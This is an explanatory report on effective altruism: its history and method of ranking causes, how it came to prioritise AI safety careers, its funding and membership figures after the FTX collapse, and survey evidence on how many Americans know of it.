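# Effective altruism and careers in AI safety: the movement's reach, its public profile and the pressure it puts on researchers

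## What effective altruism is and why it turned to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of finding out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, and acting on the answers. The name also covers the community around that project. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, divides the project into an intellectual part and a practical part. The intellectual part is using evidence and argument to learn what does the most good per unit of resources, and the practical part is applying the results. "Good" here means wellbeing, at least as a first approximation, and everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

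The definition covers how best to use whatever a person has already decided to give, not how much they are obliged to give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted the definition to exclude any required sacrifice.

Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report that many effective altruists have gravitated to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to safety work in particular, because they believe advanced AI may well destroy humanity unless someone finds a way to control it. This is a strange turn for a movement that began with charity for the world's poorest people, and it takes several steps of argument to explain.

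### From a shallow pond to a set of organisations

The first step is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, an essay the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food and shelter. Singer (1972) argued that people who can prevent something bad without giving up anything "of comparable moral importance" ought to do so. For example, a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it ought to wade in, since muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death.

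Singer then rejected two excuses for not helping. He argued that a child ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child, because distance affects how likely people are to help but not whether they should. He also argued that the presence of other people who could help doesn't reduce anyone's duty. A £5 gift from everyone might have covered the refugees' needs, but not everyone was going to give £5, so a person who gave more would still prevent more suffering. Philosophers have long disputed whether this asks too much of people. The argument matters to the history of EA because some readers took its conclusion literally.

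Those readers were a small group of Oxford students. In 2026 Singer recalled, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, talking to them less than twenty years earlier, when they were trying to get the most out of every pound they could donate and had found that some charities were hundreds of times more effective than others. Two Americans working in finance, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had meanwhile come to similar conclusions. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, they quit their jobs in 2007 to start GiveWell, which studies charities and publishes how much good each one does with its money. In 2009 MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income.

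Two more organisations followed in 2011. 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, advises people on which careers do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began as an umbrella for several of these groups, and the seventeen people involved in founding it chose the term "effective altruism" on 3 December that year. CEA now runs the main conferences and online forum and supports local groups. It does not direct the movement, which has no leader, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

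### How effective altruists compare problems

MacAskill once worked as a street fundraiser. He told Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that passers-by would often sign up to give £10 a month with little thought, though none of them would have bought shares that way. Cause prioritisation is the attempt to compare problems, with the care people give to investments, before choosing one to work on.

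Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, came to the idea through data Ord showed him, which ranked health treatments by how much ill health each averted per dollar. The best, such as childhood vaccination, did about 60 times as well as the median treatment and 15,000 times as well as the worst. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd concedes that mistakes in the original analysis overstated the top result, but the best treatments stayed at the top after the correction.

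Comparing one treatment with another is fairly easy, because both produce health. Comparing malaria with climate change is harder, and for that effective altruists use three factors:

- **Scale:** how much better the world would be if people solved the problem.
- **Neglectedness:** how little money or labour already goes into it.
- **Tractability:** what fraction of the problem would go away if the resources doubled. 80,000 Hours calls this "solvability".

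Neglectedness comes in because of diminishing returns. Early workers take the easiest opportunities, so if two problems are equally large and one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one is about ten times harder, as 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains. The grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving devised the scheme, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it a quantitative form in which the factors multiply:

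*good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)*

The first term is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. When the terms are multiplied, the middle quantities cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar or worker.

Terrorism and pandemics make a simple pair to try it on, with figures from the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*.

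| | Terrorism | Pandemics | Advantage to pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale: deaths over about 50 years | 500,000 | 21 million (COVID-19 alone) | 42 times |
| Neglectedness: US spending per year | $280 billion | $8 billion | 35 times |
| Tractability | no figure | no figure | assume equal |
| Product | | | about 1,470 times |

On these numbers, an extra dollar does about 1,470 times as much good against pandemics as against terrorism. A difference in tractability could in principle reverse that. But if doubling counterterrorism spending would prevent 10 per cent of terrorist deaths, the extra dollar would do more good there only if doubling pandemic spending would prevent less than 0.007 per cent of pandemic deaths.

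The inputs are rough, and one is mismatched because it sets worldwide deaths against American spending. 80,000 Hours warns that redefining a problem's boundaries can make it look more or less pressing, and that narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones. People who use the method accept this because the gaps between problems are often so wide that a fivefold or tenfold error wouldn't change the ranking. That defence is good where someone has counted the deaths and the spending.

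A fourth consideration when choosing a career is personal fit, or how well someone is likely to do in the job compared with others who might take it. A worker who finds the field totally demotivating will achieve almost nothing in it, however high the problem scores on the other three.

### From poverty to extinction

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* traces how the organisation's advice changed and contains most of the argument for focusing on AI. In 2009 its founders were looking at global poverty. A person on the US poverty line is about 20 times richer than the world's poorest 800 million people, so help should go about 20 times as far for the poorest. Choosing the best health programmes might multiply the benefit by another five, for a hundredfold gain over social work in a rich country. Looking for large, overlooked groups also led the founders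 to animals in factory farms, and then to future generations.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The case for counting future people starts with the example of someone who drops broken glass in a forest. If a child will cut her foot on it in a hundred years, dropping it was still wrong. If Earth stays habitable, a million more generations could live on it over the next 100 million years, assuming one generation per century, and none of those people can vote or buy anything today.

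For people alive now, a nuclear war that kills everybody is only about 1 per cent worse than one that kills 99 per cent of people and is followed by civilisation's recovery. But extinction also prevents all the generations that would have followed, so anyone who counts them must think it vastly worse. This is why the movement is interested in existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

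80,000 Hours expects climate change to do enormous damage but thinks it unlikely to end civilisation. It worries more about engineered pandemics and, above all, AI, because people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or a dictator might use such systems to take power permanently. *80 000 hours focus area recommendations* records that the organisation's 2016 scores already rated work on AI risk over a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries. In April 2025 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. It also says it is "pretty sure" its ordering of problems is wrong in some ways.

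Two groups outside the charity world supplied much of this. One was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom was based. He argued that people who care about long-run welfare should judge an action by whether it raises or lowers existential risk, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the problem of controlling AI to a wide readership. 80,000 Hours credits the institute's researchers with first showing it what concern for future generations implies.

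The other was the rationalist community, an online circle of people who try to reason better about evidence and probability. Rao (2026) writes in *EA Safety* that it began around 2006–07 with the blog Overcoming Bias. Its central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more capable than people might kill everyone. According to The Standard, the community shares many members and ideas with EA. Roughly, Bostrom gave effective altruists a reason to prioritize preventing extinction, and the rationalists brought a long-standing conviction that AI was its most likely cause, though Bostrom wrote about AI too.

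The last step is neglectedness. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and containing them if they do not). *Effective altruism in depth* gives "a few thousand" for alignment alone, compared with hundreds of thousands or more who make AI more powerful. The two estimates probably differ because they count different people as working on the problem. The difference matters somewhat, because with three times as many people in the field, each newcomer adds about a third as much.

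Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI carries a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, that 1,000 people work on preventing it, and that doubling their number would remove 1 per cent of the danger. One more worker increases the effort by a thousandth, and so removes a thousandth of 1 per cent of the 10 per cent risk, or one chance in a million. With eight billion people now alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation, or on average across all possible outcomes. If a million future generations are counted too, no ordinary charity can match the expected benefit.

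### Small chances of vast outcomes

An expected-value calculation treats a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people as equal to saving 8,000 for certain. 80,000 Hours says it scores a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10 per cent reduction in it, and acknowledges that people who dislike risk may not value the two equally.

Many critics reject the argument at this point. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, a leader first published in The Economist, objects that extinction is so dire that, in crude moral arithmetic, even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive today. It adds that nobody can really assess calculations that depend on unknown numbers of people and unknown technologies, because the margins of error are too large for the answer to be useful.

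Singer has often complained that some effective altruists give extinction too much attention. But he also holds that AI could do extreme harm without killing everyone, and that preventing such harm "is no longer a long-term matter" (translated from Spanish). On that view, a person can care about AI risk without considering the far future.

This answers the first half of the objection well enough, because the 8,000 lives above include nobody unborn. It does much less for the second half, because the figure still rests on guesses. The least certain of these is tractability, which 80,000 Hours says is typically the hardest factor to score. If doubling the workforce would remove 0.001 per cent of the danger instead of 1 per cent, the estimate falls from 8,000 lives to eight. A $100,000 donation to the best global health charities would save between 18 and 33 lives, at the $5,500 or $3,000 per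 life that EA organisations quote. So someone who counts only the living could favour either cause, depending on tractability, which nobody has measured. Longtermists can restore the huge total by adding future generations back in, but their argument then depends more heavily on the step that the critics reject.

Not all effective altruists have turned to AI. Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 of them, in which 61 per cent preferred to spend the movement's resources on relieving the present suffering of people and animals, while 35 per cent favoured long-term causes, including AI safety. He thinks concern about AI has risen a good deal since.

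### The jobs and who pays for them

Technical researchers in AI safety test AI models for dangerous behaviour, study what happens inside them and look for training methods that keep them acting as people intend. Policy staff work out rules for governments and companies, and others run courses, hiring and grantmaking. Some of the research posts are at universities, such as those at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell helped to found. Many are in the safety teams of AI companies, which fund the posts themselves.

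Much of the rest depends on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a main funder of the field, and its money comes largely from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) names him and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, among the movement's patrons. Sam Bankman-Fried was another until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

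## How large the movement is and how it has grown

Effective altruism has no formal membership, so its size depends on who is counted. About 2,000 people filled in the movement's own survey in 2024, and about 86,000 donors gave in 2025 through organisations that follow its methods.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is an example of how hard it is to decide who counts as part of the movement. Moore (2026) writes in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that Amodei took Giving What We Can's 10 per cent pledge as a student. But Amodei says he is not part of the movement, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. The Economist's leader in Hindustan Times says effective altruists "are not numerous" but gives no count.

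### The EA Survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey every year or two. Rethink Priorities' *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or engaged with the community "however loosely", and asked people to share the link. 2,078 people took part.

Survey turnout is a poor guide to the movement's growth because it depends on how widely people share the link and how many choose to answer. The question about gender was answered by 1,160 people in 2017, 2,651 in 2018, 1,621 in 2020, 3,245 in 2022 and 1,916 in 2024. The movement is unlikely to have more than doubled in a year and then lost two-fifths of its members by 2020, so the 41 per cent drop between 2022 and 2024 is only weak evidence that people left. The organisers couldn't trace about three-quarters of the 2022 respondents in 2024, but some of them may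 have skipped the survey or given a different email address.

Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* explains that correcting a lopsided sample of effective altruists is barely possible, because nobody has a full list of them to compare it with. Pollsters usually use a census for this. The survey's organisers suspect that less engaged people are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

### Pledges and donors

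More than 7,000 people from 95 countries had taken Giving What We Can's pledge by March 2022, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022). The total reached 10,000 in August 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025), an average increase of a little under 900 pledgers a year. The organisation gained about 1,100 in 2025 and was aiming for roughly 1,500 in 2026, according to its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026).

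A running total like this hardly ever falls, so a bad year may not show up in it. Someone who pledged in 2012 and lost interest in 2015 is still counted unless they cancel, and cancelling didn't always remove them. In summer 2025 the public counter was about 260 higher than the number of active pledgers because it included cancelled pledges and ones that had yet to start.

People can also keep a pledge to give money without ever meeting another effective altruist. The Centre for Effective Altruism's conferences produced 151 full pledges in 2025, about one in seven of that year's total. Many people involved in the movement never pledge. At that year's New York conference, which set a record for pledges, only 8 per cent of attendees made one, and nearly half of those were trial pledges.

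Pledgers gave more than $50 million in 2024, an average of roughly $5,000 each. The typical gift is probably smaller, since Moore notes that a few large donors account for much of the giving at almost every organisation of this kind. His figure of 86,000 donors adds up the numbers each organisation reported, so anyone who gave through two of them is counted twice. He treats it only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

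### Conferences, groups and the most committed members

CEA's main conferences, EA Global, admit people by application. The 2025 London event had 1,596 attendees, and EA Global staff believed it was probably the largest gathering of effective altruists ever. Across the year, 2,943 different people attended an EA Global, up from 2,294 in 2024. Attendance at EAGx, a series of locally organised conferences, rose from 2,866 to 3,238. CEA's post reports this as 20 per cent growth, but the increase is 13 per cent by its own counts. These numbers are only a rough guide to the movement's size, because they depend on how many places CEA offers and whom it admits, and a committed member can easily miss a year.

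Local groups are harder to count. In 2025, groups in CEA's main support scheme brought about 1,500 people to introductory events and had about 275 highly engaged members, while a pilot scheme at a few universities brought in 638 people and had 84 highly engaged members. These figures exclude other groups and the many individuals who don't belong to one. Only 22 per cent of American respondents to the EA Survey and 26 per cent of British ones belonged to a local group, though in many other countries the share was between 40 and 80 per cent.

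CEA has tried to combine its records into one model with several levels of engagement. A person counts at a level if they did any of the activities listed for that level during the year, or if they qualified for a higher level.

| What people did | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took a step to learn more, such as reading three pages of the website or logging in to the forum | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Engaged repeatedly, for example by finishing a course or attending an EAGx | 8,000 | 10,000 |
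| Began to act on the ideas in a substantial way, mainly judged by attending EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Took a recognisably high-impact job after a CEA programme | 2,250 | 2,700 |

The 4,900 figure is the closest there is to a count of highly engaged members. CEA concedes that going to a conference doesn't commit anyone to anything, but uses attendance because the admissions bar is close to the level of commitment it has in mind. Conferences and groups account for at most 3,300 of the 4,900, and the rest presumably qualified through their jobs. The 4,900 figure is partly a projection, because a data supplier's fault cut off the records in November 2025. It also leaves out people who contribute mainly by donating.

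Dutch figures allow a rough check of the movement's size. EA Netherlands supports about 750 actively involved people, and 5.8 per cent of EA Survey respondents are from the Netherlands. If active members there are as likely to respond as those elsewhere, there are about 13,000 worldwide. The same figures imply that only about one in six active Dutch members took the 2024 survey. The worldwide estimate is crude, but it is close enough to CEA's 10,000 repeat participants to make both numbers more believable. The movement probably has somewhat more than 10,000 active members, and perhaps half of them have let it seriously shape their work or their giving.

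### The FTX collapse and the recovery

According to AFP, effective altruism grew steadily until 2022. Its best-known follower at the time was Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune to give away, a strategy effective altruists call earning to give. After FTX failed, a court convicted him of fraud and in 2024 sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The financial damage from FTX's collapse is hard to measure, because grant records don't include promised money that never arrived. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* compiles grants from the movement's main funders, adjusted for inflation. In his original figures, grants fell between 2022 and 2024 by 9 per cent for global health, 13 per cent for long-term risks and 23 per cent for animal welfare. He first read this as a steady decline since FTX, but withdrew that reading after readers pointed him to funders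 he had left out. Moore has Coefficient Giving's total flat at about $650 million a year from 2022 until 2024. Funding therefore most likely stalled for two years rather than collapsing.

The loss of trust is clearer. In a Rethink Priorities survey from the winter of 2023–24, summarised by Longterm Wiki, 39 per cent of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year, and 46 per cent wanted more reform of the community. Average satisfaction had fallen slightly, from 6.99 to 6.77, but the earlier figure dates from after FTX's collapse, so the comparison leaves out any immediate damage. Respondents also complained about weak leadership and too much emphasis on AI, so FTX does not explain all of the dissatisfaction.

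CEA's programmes shrank moderately in both 2023 and 2024. According to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*, its leaders feared a downward spiral that could end the movement, and they built their 2025–26 strategy around reversing the decline. They also struggled to hire communications staff, partly because the movement's damaged reputation made some candidates nervous. The communications team began 2025 with one full-time member and ended the year with three, short of the seven they wanted.

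In November 2026 Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, told AFP, "We're on an up right now". He pointed to attendance at the New York conference in mid-October, though AFP's report doesn't give a number. CEA's figures for 2025 support him. Every level in the table grew by 20 to 25 per cent, against targets of 7.5 to 10 per cent, while like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4 per cent.

But these figures measure CEA's programmes, which changed. CEA ran nine EA Summits in 2025, up from three, and attendance rose from 409 to 1,095. Some of those people may already have been active without appearing in CEA's records. Use of the online forum, which was available throughout both years, barely changed, with 11,419 people logging in during 2025 and 11,318 the year before. About 13,700 had logged in during the year to August 2023, although the arguments over FTX probably drew an unusual number of readers.

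Some of the growth is harder to explain away. CEA says EA Global grew by 28 per cent without lowering its admissions bar, though it had also put more effort into advertising the event. Giving What We Can is a separate organisation, and its *2025 Impact evaluation* reports a 24 per cent rise in new pledges over the same year. It would be odd for both to rise that much if the movement were still shrinking.

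It is less clear whether the movement is back to its 2022 size, because CEA's table starts in 2024. If engagement had fallen by a hypothetical 10 per cent in each of the two bad years, growth of 22 per cent in 2025 would have returned it almost exactly to its level before FTX collapsed.

CEA has published a goal of 10 to 15 per cent growth for 2026 but no results yet, so Robinson's claim about that year rests mostly on his word. Funding is the exception. GiveWell committed over $400 million in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as the $418 million it committed in all of 2025, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The movement has also had far more press coverage, which The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* attributes to the movement's feud with the Trump administration. Such coverage can make more people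 aware of the movement, but it doesn't show that more have joined.

### Who the members are

The 2024 EA Survey gives the best available picture of the movement, though it probably over-represents the most enthusiastic people. Respondents were 69 per cent men and 26 per cent women, and 75 per cent were white. Far more were in the United States than in any other country. Of those who named a university, almost 80 per cent had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and almost 30 per cent one in the top 25. Seventy per cent of respondents leaned left politically, under 5 per cent leaned right, and a quarter were vegan.

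Survey respondents are getting older. Their median age rose from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024, and the share who were undergraduates fell from 18 per cent in 2020 to 9 per cent. This is partly because newcomers now get involved at about 28 on average, compared with 25 in the earliest cohorts.

Research was the most common career strategy, at 18.5 per cent. Earning to give came next at 15 per cent, up from about 10 per cent in 2022, so Bankman-Fried's disgrace doesn't seem to have put people off it. Among highly engaged respondents, 42 per cent said their main way of doing good was to work full time on an important cause, compared with 12 per cent of the less engaged, who were much more likely to rely on donating.

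### How their causes have shifted

Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first asked about them. Climate change, nuclear security and mental health all had their lowest ratings in 2024. That year, about 70 per cent of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about the same share gave global health that rating. AI risk was slightly more likely than global health to be a respondent's single top cause.

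Respondents' level of engagement predicted their priorities far better than gender or any other demographic trait. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk, animal welfare and building the movement more highly, while less engaged respondents favoured global health and climate change. Involvement may change people's minds, or people who already worry about AI may get more involved. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Respondents who accepted longtermism also tended to rate AI risk higher, and those more willing to defer to mainstream experts rated it lower.

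The 61 and 35 per cent that Singer quotes match the average answers to a survey question about how to divide the movement's resources. The 61 per cent combines 36.6 per cent for people and 24.3 per cent for animals. (With 10 per cent for everything else, the published averages add up to slightly more than 100.) Because these figures are average shares of resources, they don't mean that 61 per cent of effective altruists put present suffering first.

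### AI and global health in the budget

Robinson accepts that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but he told AFP that global health and development has for many years received "much more money than AI". Moore's estimates for 2025 can be used to check this. He counted donations to charities or funds that an impact-focused evaluator had backed, and sorted them by cause with help from the AI model Claude, so each cause's share is approximate. The dollar amounts below are calculated from his totals and percentages.

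| | All organisations | Coefficient Giving | GiveWell | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $2 billion | $1 billion | $490 million | $490 million |
| Global health | 50% ($1 billion) | 35% ($350 million) | 100% ($490 million) | 40% ($200 million) |
| Catastrophic risks, including AI | 30% ($600 million) | 50% ($500 million) | none | 20% ($100 million) |
| Animal welfare | 10% ($200 million) | 10% ($100 million) | none | 10% ($50 million) |

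Robinson is right about the movement as a whole. Global health received about $1 billion, while AI, pandemics and other catastrophic risks combined received $600 million. The gap was proportionally wider the year before, when catastrophic risks received about 20 per cent of the $1.2 billion total.

His claim does not hold for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. The contrast is starker in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), which reports that nearly $490 million of about $840 million went to long-term risks in 2025, mostly AI safety, and only about $150 million to global health. In it, Jacob Davis argues from these figures that AI has come to dominate the movement. He took them from the *EA Grants Database*, which gathers what funders choose to publish, but Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the funder's total at over $1 billion.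 Davis's and Moore's figures are close for long-term risks and differ almost entirely in global health, so the database may be missing some of those grants, or may credit them to another organisation such as GiveWell.

The shift in money towards catastrophic risks is largely due to Coefficient Giving. Among funders other than Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, the share going to those risks fell from 30 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025.

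How the movement divides its money is a poor guide to where its members work. A large global health grant might pay for millions of bed nets, while a much smaller AI safety grant can pay for a team of researchers. More members could therefore easily work in AI safety than in global health, even if AI safety receives less money.

Coefficient Giving is expanding its global health giving in 2026 and 2027, and describes its $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommendations as the largest single step in that expansion. It is also urgently expanding its work on AI and biosecurity. Moore expects that newly wealthy donors, including Amodei, could bring the movement's largest funding increase yet, but he doesn't know when the money will arrive or how much of it they will give on effective altruist principles.

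## How many people have heard of effective altruism

In early 2025 about 12 per cent of American adults claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 1 to 2 per cent could explain it even loosely. The people who could explain it number roughly three to five million, out of some 260 million adults, or a few hundred for every active member of the movement worldwide.

Both percentages come from Rethink Priorities, which has polled the American public about EA several times since 2022. Much of the effort in these polls goes into distinguishing people who know the term from those who only think they do.

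### How the surveys work

YouGov polled 1,000 Americans some time after FTX collapsed and reported that 22 per cent were familiar with effective altruism, which would be nearly 60 million people. That figure may be too high, because people often tell pollsters they have heard of something when they haven't. Some don't want to look ignorant, and others tick anything that sounds familiar. "Effective altruism" is easy to mistake for something familiar, because anyone who knows the two words can guess roughly what the phrase means.

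The researchers behind Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a survey of 4,890 adults between July and September 2024, used several checks to get past this problem:

1. CloudResearch, a company that runs online survey panels, recruited people without telling them the subject. It filled quotas for age, sex, race, income, education, region and party. Of the 8,034 who started, the researchers kept 4,890, after removing people who dropped out, failed attention checks, looked like bots or duplicates, or kept ticking things that don't exist.
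2. Respondents ticked every term they had heard of on a list. The list mixed "effective altruism" with other real terms, such as "evidence-based medicine", and with the invented "Globally Neutral Advocacy". Anyone who ticked "effective altruism" counted towards claimed awareness.
3. Those who ticked it said whether they had at least a basic understanding of what it meant.
4. Those who said yes had to explain it briefly.
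5. A trained coder judged each explanation, and the AI model Claude Sonnet judged it by the same criteria. Where the two disagreed, the researchers looked again. They didn't count definitions that people had copied or lightly reworded.
6. The researchers adjusted the results to match the US adult population.

The coders used a stringent threshold and a permissive one. An explanation met the stringent threshold if it referred unmistakably to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to someone associated with the movement. An allusion to such ideas was enough for the permissive threshold. "Comparing charities to see which saves the most lives per dollar" would presumably meet the stringent threshold, while "giving in a way that works" might barely meet the permissive one. The permissive percentage includes everyone who met the stringent threshold.

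For the adjustment in the last step, the researchers first use a statistical model to estimate how awareness varies with education, age, income and other traits among the respondents. They then apply those estimates to census counts of adults in each group. As an invented example, suppose 5 per cent of graduates and 1 per cent of everyone else know of EA. If graduates make up half the sample but only a third of the country's adults, the raw figure is 3 per cent and the adjusted figure is about 2.3 per cent.

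The model can't correct for traits it leaves out. People who join online survey panels may differ from their neighbours of the same age, education and income, for instance by reading more online. The estimate also rests on very few people, since 1 to 2 per cent of 4,890 is about 50 to 100. Rethink Priorities warns that such a low figure could shift noticeably if recruiters happened to reach a group of people who knew the movement well.

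Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for the survey. It has an interest in what the public thinks of EA, though the finding that hardly anyone knows about the movement isn't flattering.

### Whether awareness has fallen

Rethink Priorities has published comparable-looking results for four dates.

| Survey | Claimed | Permissive | Stringent |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (6,130 people) | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
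| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 (4,890 people) | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 (about 5,600 people) | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% or less |

The researchers changed their methods between 2022 and 2024, which could account for much of the sharp drop in measured awareness of effective altruism.

They recruited the 2022 respondents through a different company, Prolific, whose volunteers may have been better informed. They also asked everyone who ticked "effective altruism" in 2022 to explain it, whereas in 2024 they asked only those who claimed a basic understanding. That change probably mattered little, because few people in 2022 who said they lacked a basic understanding gave a passable explanation.

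Cheating was a bigger problem. The 2022 list included "gastronomic realism", a real but very obscure term. In the whole sample, 2.8 per cent claimed to know it, compared with 10.4 per cent of those who had met the stringent threshold for EA. The researchers suspected that some people in the latter group had looked up "effective altruism" before explaining it. By 2024 they were rejecting copied definitions.

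The share of claimants who passed the permissive test also fell much faster than the number of claimants. It fell from about 35 per cent in 2022 to 19 per cent in 2023 and between 8 and 17 per cent in the two later surveys, while claimed awareness fell by only a little over a third. If people had been forgetting about EA, the two should have fallen by similar proportions. Tighter checking fits this pattern better, although real awareness could also have declined.

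The last two surveys are the best to compare because they belong to the same project and used the same thresholds. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between them. The 2023 survey came nearly a year after FTX's collapse had put the movement in the news, so the figure should have risen if that publicity had taught many Americans what EA was.

Some people who saw the 2022 results thought that even 2.6 per cent was far too high, and one guessed 0.1 per cent. Rethink Priorities replied that a figure of 0.1 per cent would mean one moderately engaged effective altruist for about every 50 Americans who had heard of the movement. A ratio that high is hard to believe, because most people who hear of an idea never act on it.

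### Why false claims can't simply be subtracted

In both 2024 and 2025, 8 per cent of adults claimed to have heard of Globally Neutral Advocacy, which doesn't exist. If 8 per cent is the normal rate of false claims, subtracting it from the 12 per cent who claimed to know of EA leaves 4 per cent, which is still at least twice the share who could explain EA.

The subtraction is unreliable because people are more likely to claim falsely that they have heard of some phrases than others. About 5 per cent claimed to have heard of longtermism, so the same subtraction would put true awareness of it at minus 3 per cent. For "effective giving" the figure was 21 per cent, probably because most people understand the idea and assume they have heard the term.

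A slightly better calculation allows for the fact that only people who don't know a term can claim it falsely:

*claimed = true + (false-claim rate) × (1 − true)*

If 12 per cent of people claim to have heard of effective altruism and the false-claim rate is 8 per cent, true awareness is 4.3 per cent, which is even further from the coded result. A false-claim rate of 10.7 per cent would put true awareness at 1.5 per cent. The two estimates would therefore agree if people were only slightly more likely to falsely claim they had heard of "effective altruism" than of "Globally Neutral Advocacy".

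Part of the gap may also be real. Someone who remembers the phrase from an article about Sam Bankman-Fried, but has forgotten what it means, has heard of effective altruism but fails the test. The 1 to 2 per cent therefore measures how many people can explain the term, and more may have come across it. In 2022 the researchers considered this kind of error and still thought guessing and looking things up had probably pushed their estimates too high overall.

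### Who has heard of it

In 2025, awareness rose with income and education, and was highest among people aged 25 to 45 and lowest among those over 65. The 2022 survey probably overstates awareness, but it gives an idea of the gap by education: 11.7 per cent of people with a graduate degree met the permissive threshold, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who had stopped at high school.

Men were two to three times as likely as women to have heard of EA. That is close to the ratio of men to women in the EA Survey, so the difference in awareness could by itself explain why so many members are men. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the estimate rests on few people and the gap was much smaller in 2022. Awareness doesn't explain why members are young, since the median American who had heard of EA in 2022 was 37, ten years older than the median American member.

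Awareness is much higher at the universities where the movement has concentrated its outreach. People who had attended certain elite universities were more likely to know of EA than others with a university education. In a separate survey of New York University students, the psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues found that 10.6 per cent met a permissive threshold for awareness and 7.4 per cent met a stricter one. A national figure of 1 or 2 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how familiar the movement is to the students it most often recruits.

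Few people have heard of the movement's organisations either. About 6 per cent of adults claimed to have heard of GiveWell, 4 per cent of Open Philanthropy and about 1 per cent of 80,000 Hours, compared with 63 per cent for Doctors Without Borders. No more people claimed to have heard of MacAskill or Bostrom than of a person the researchers had invented. Bankman-Fried was far better known, at 20 per cent, down two points from the year before. The researchers did not check most of these claims, so the true figures are probably lower.

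### What people think of it

In 2025, between 65 and 70 per cent of respondents who met either threshold for knowing of EA felt at least slightly positive about it, and between 20 and 28 per cent felt negative. These figures are based on perhaps 60 to 110 respondents at the permissive threshold, and fewer at the stringent one.

FTX seems to explain some of the dislike. Among people who met the stringent threshold, those who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 for those who hadn't. At the permissive threshold, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. Gaps this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but they don't prove that the scandal changed anyone's mind, because people who follow financial news may differ in other ways from people who don't. Rethink Priorities also suggests that some respondents may have already disliked the movement and found FTX a convenient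 example.

Mentioning a scandal connected with EA was enough to meet the stringent threshold, so someone who knew only that Bankman-Fried belonged to the movement would have counted as highly aware. In 2024, nine respondents alluded to FTX in their explanations. All nine felt negative about EA, and they made up more than half of all respondents who did. That year, 51 per cent of the stringent group felt positive and 38 per cent negative, compared with 70 and 22 per cent of the permissive group. Counting those nine respondents as highly aware could account for much of the difference, so it may not mean that people like EA less as they learn more about it.

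At the end of the survey, Rethink Priorities gave people who hadn't heard of EA a short description of it and asked them to rate it. In 2025, 57 per cent were positive, 36 per cent neutral and 7 per cent negative.

The description was favourable. It presented effective altruists as people who "use reasoning and evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good", which few people would object to. Its only worked example compared charities by how much they achieve per dollar. Artificial intelligence came up only in the last few words, as an example of a risk to the long-term future. The description didn't mention FTX, or that money for distant strangers might come at the expense of causes closer to home. The 57 per cent therefore shows that people like the idea as its supporters describe it, and a hostile description would surely have got a lower score.

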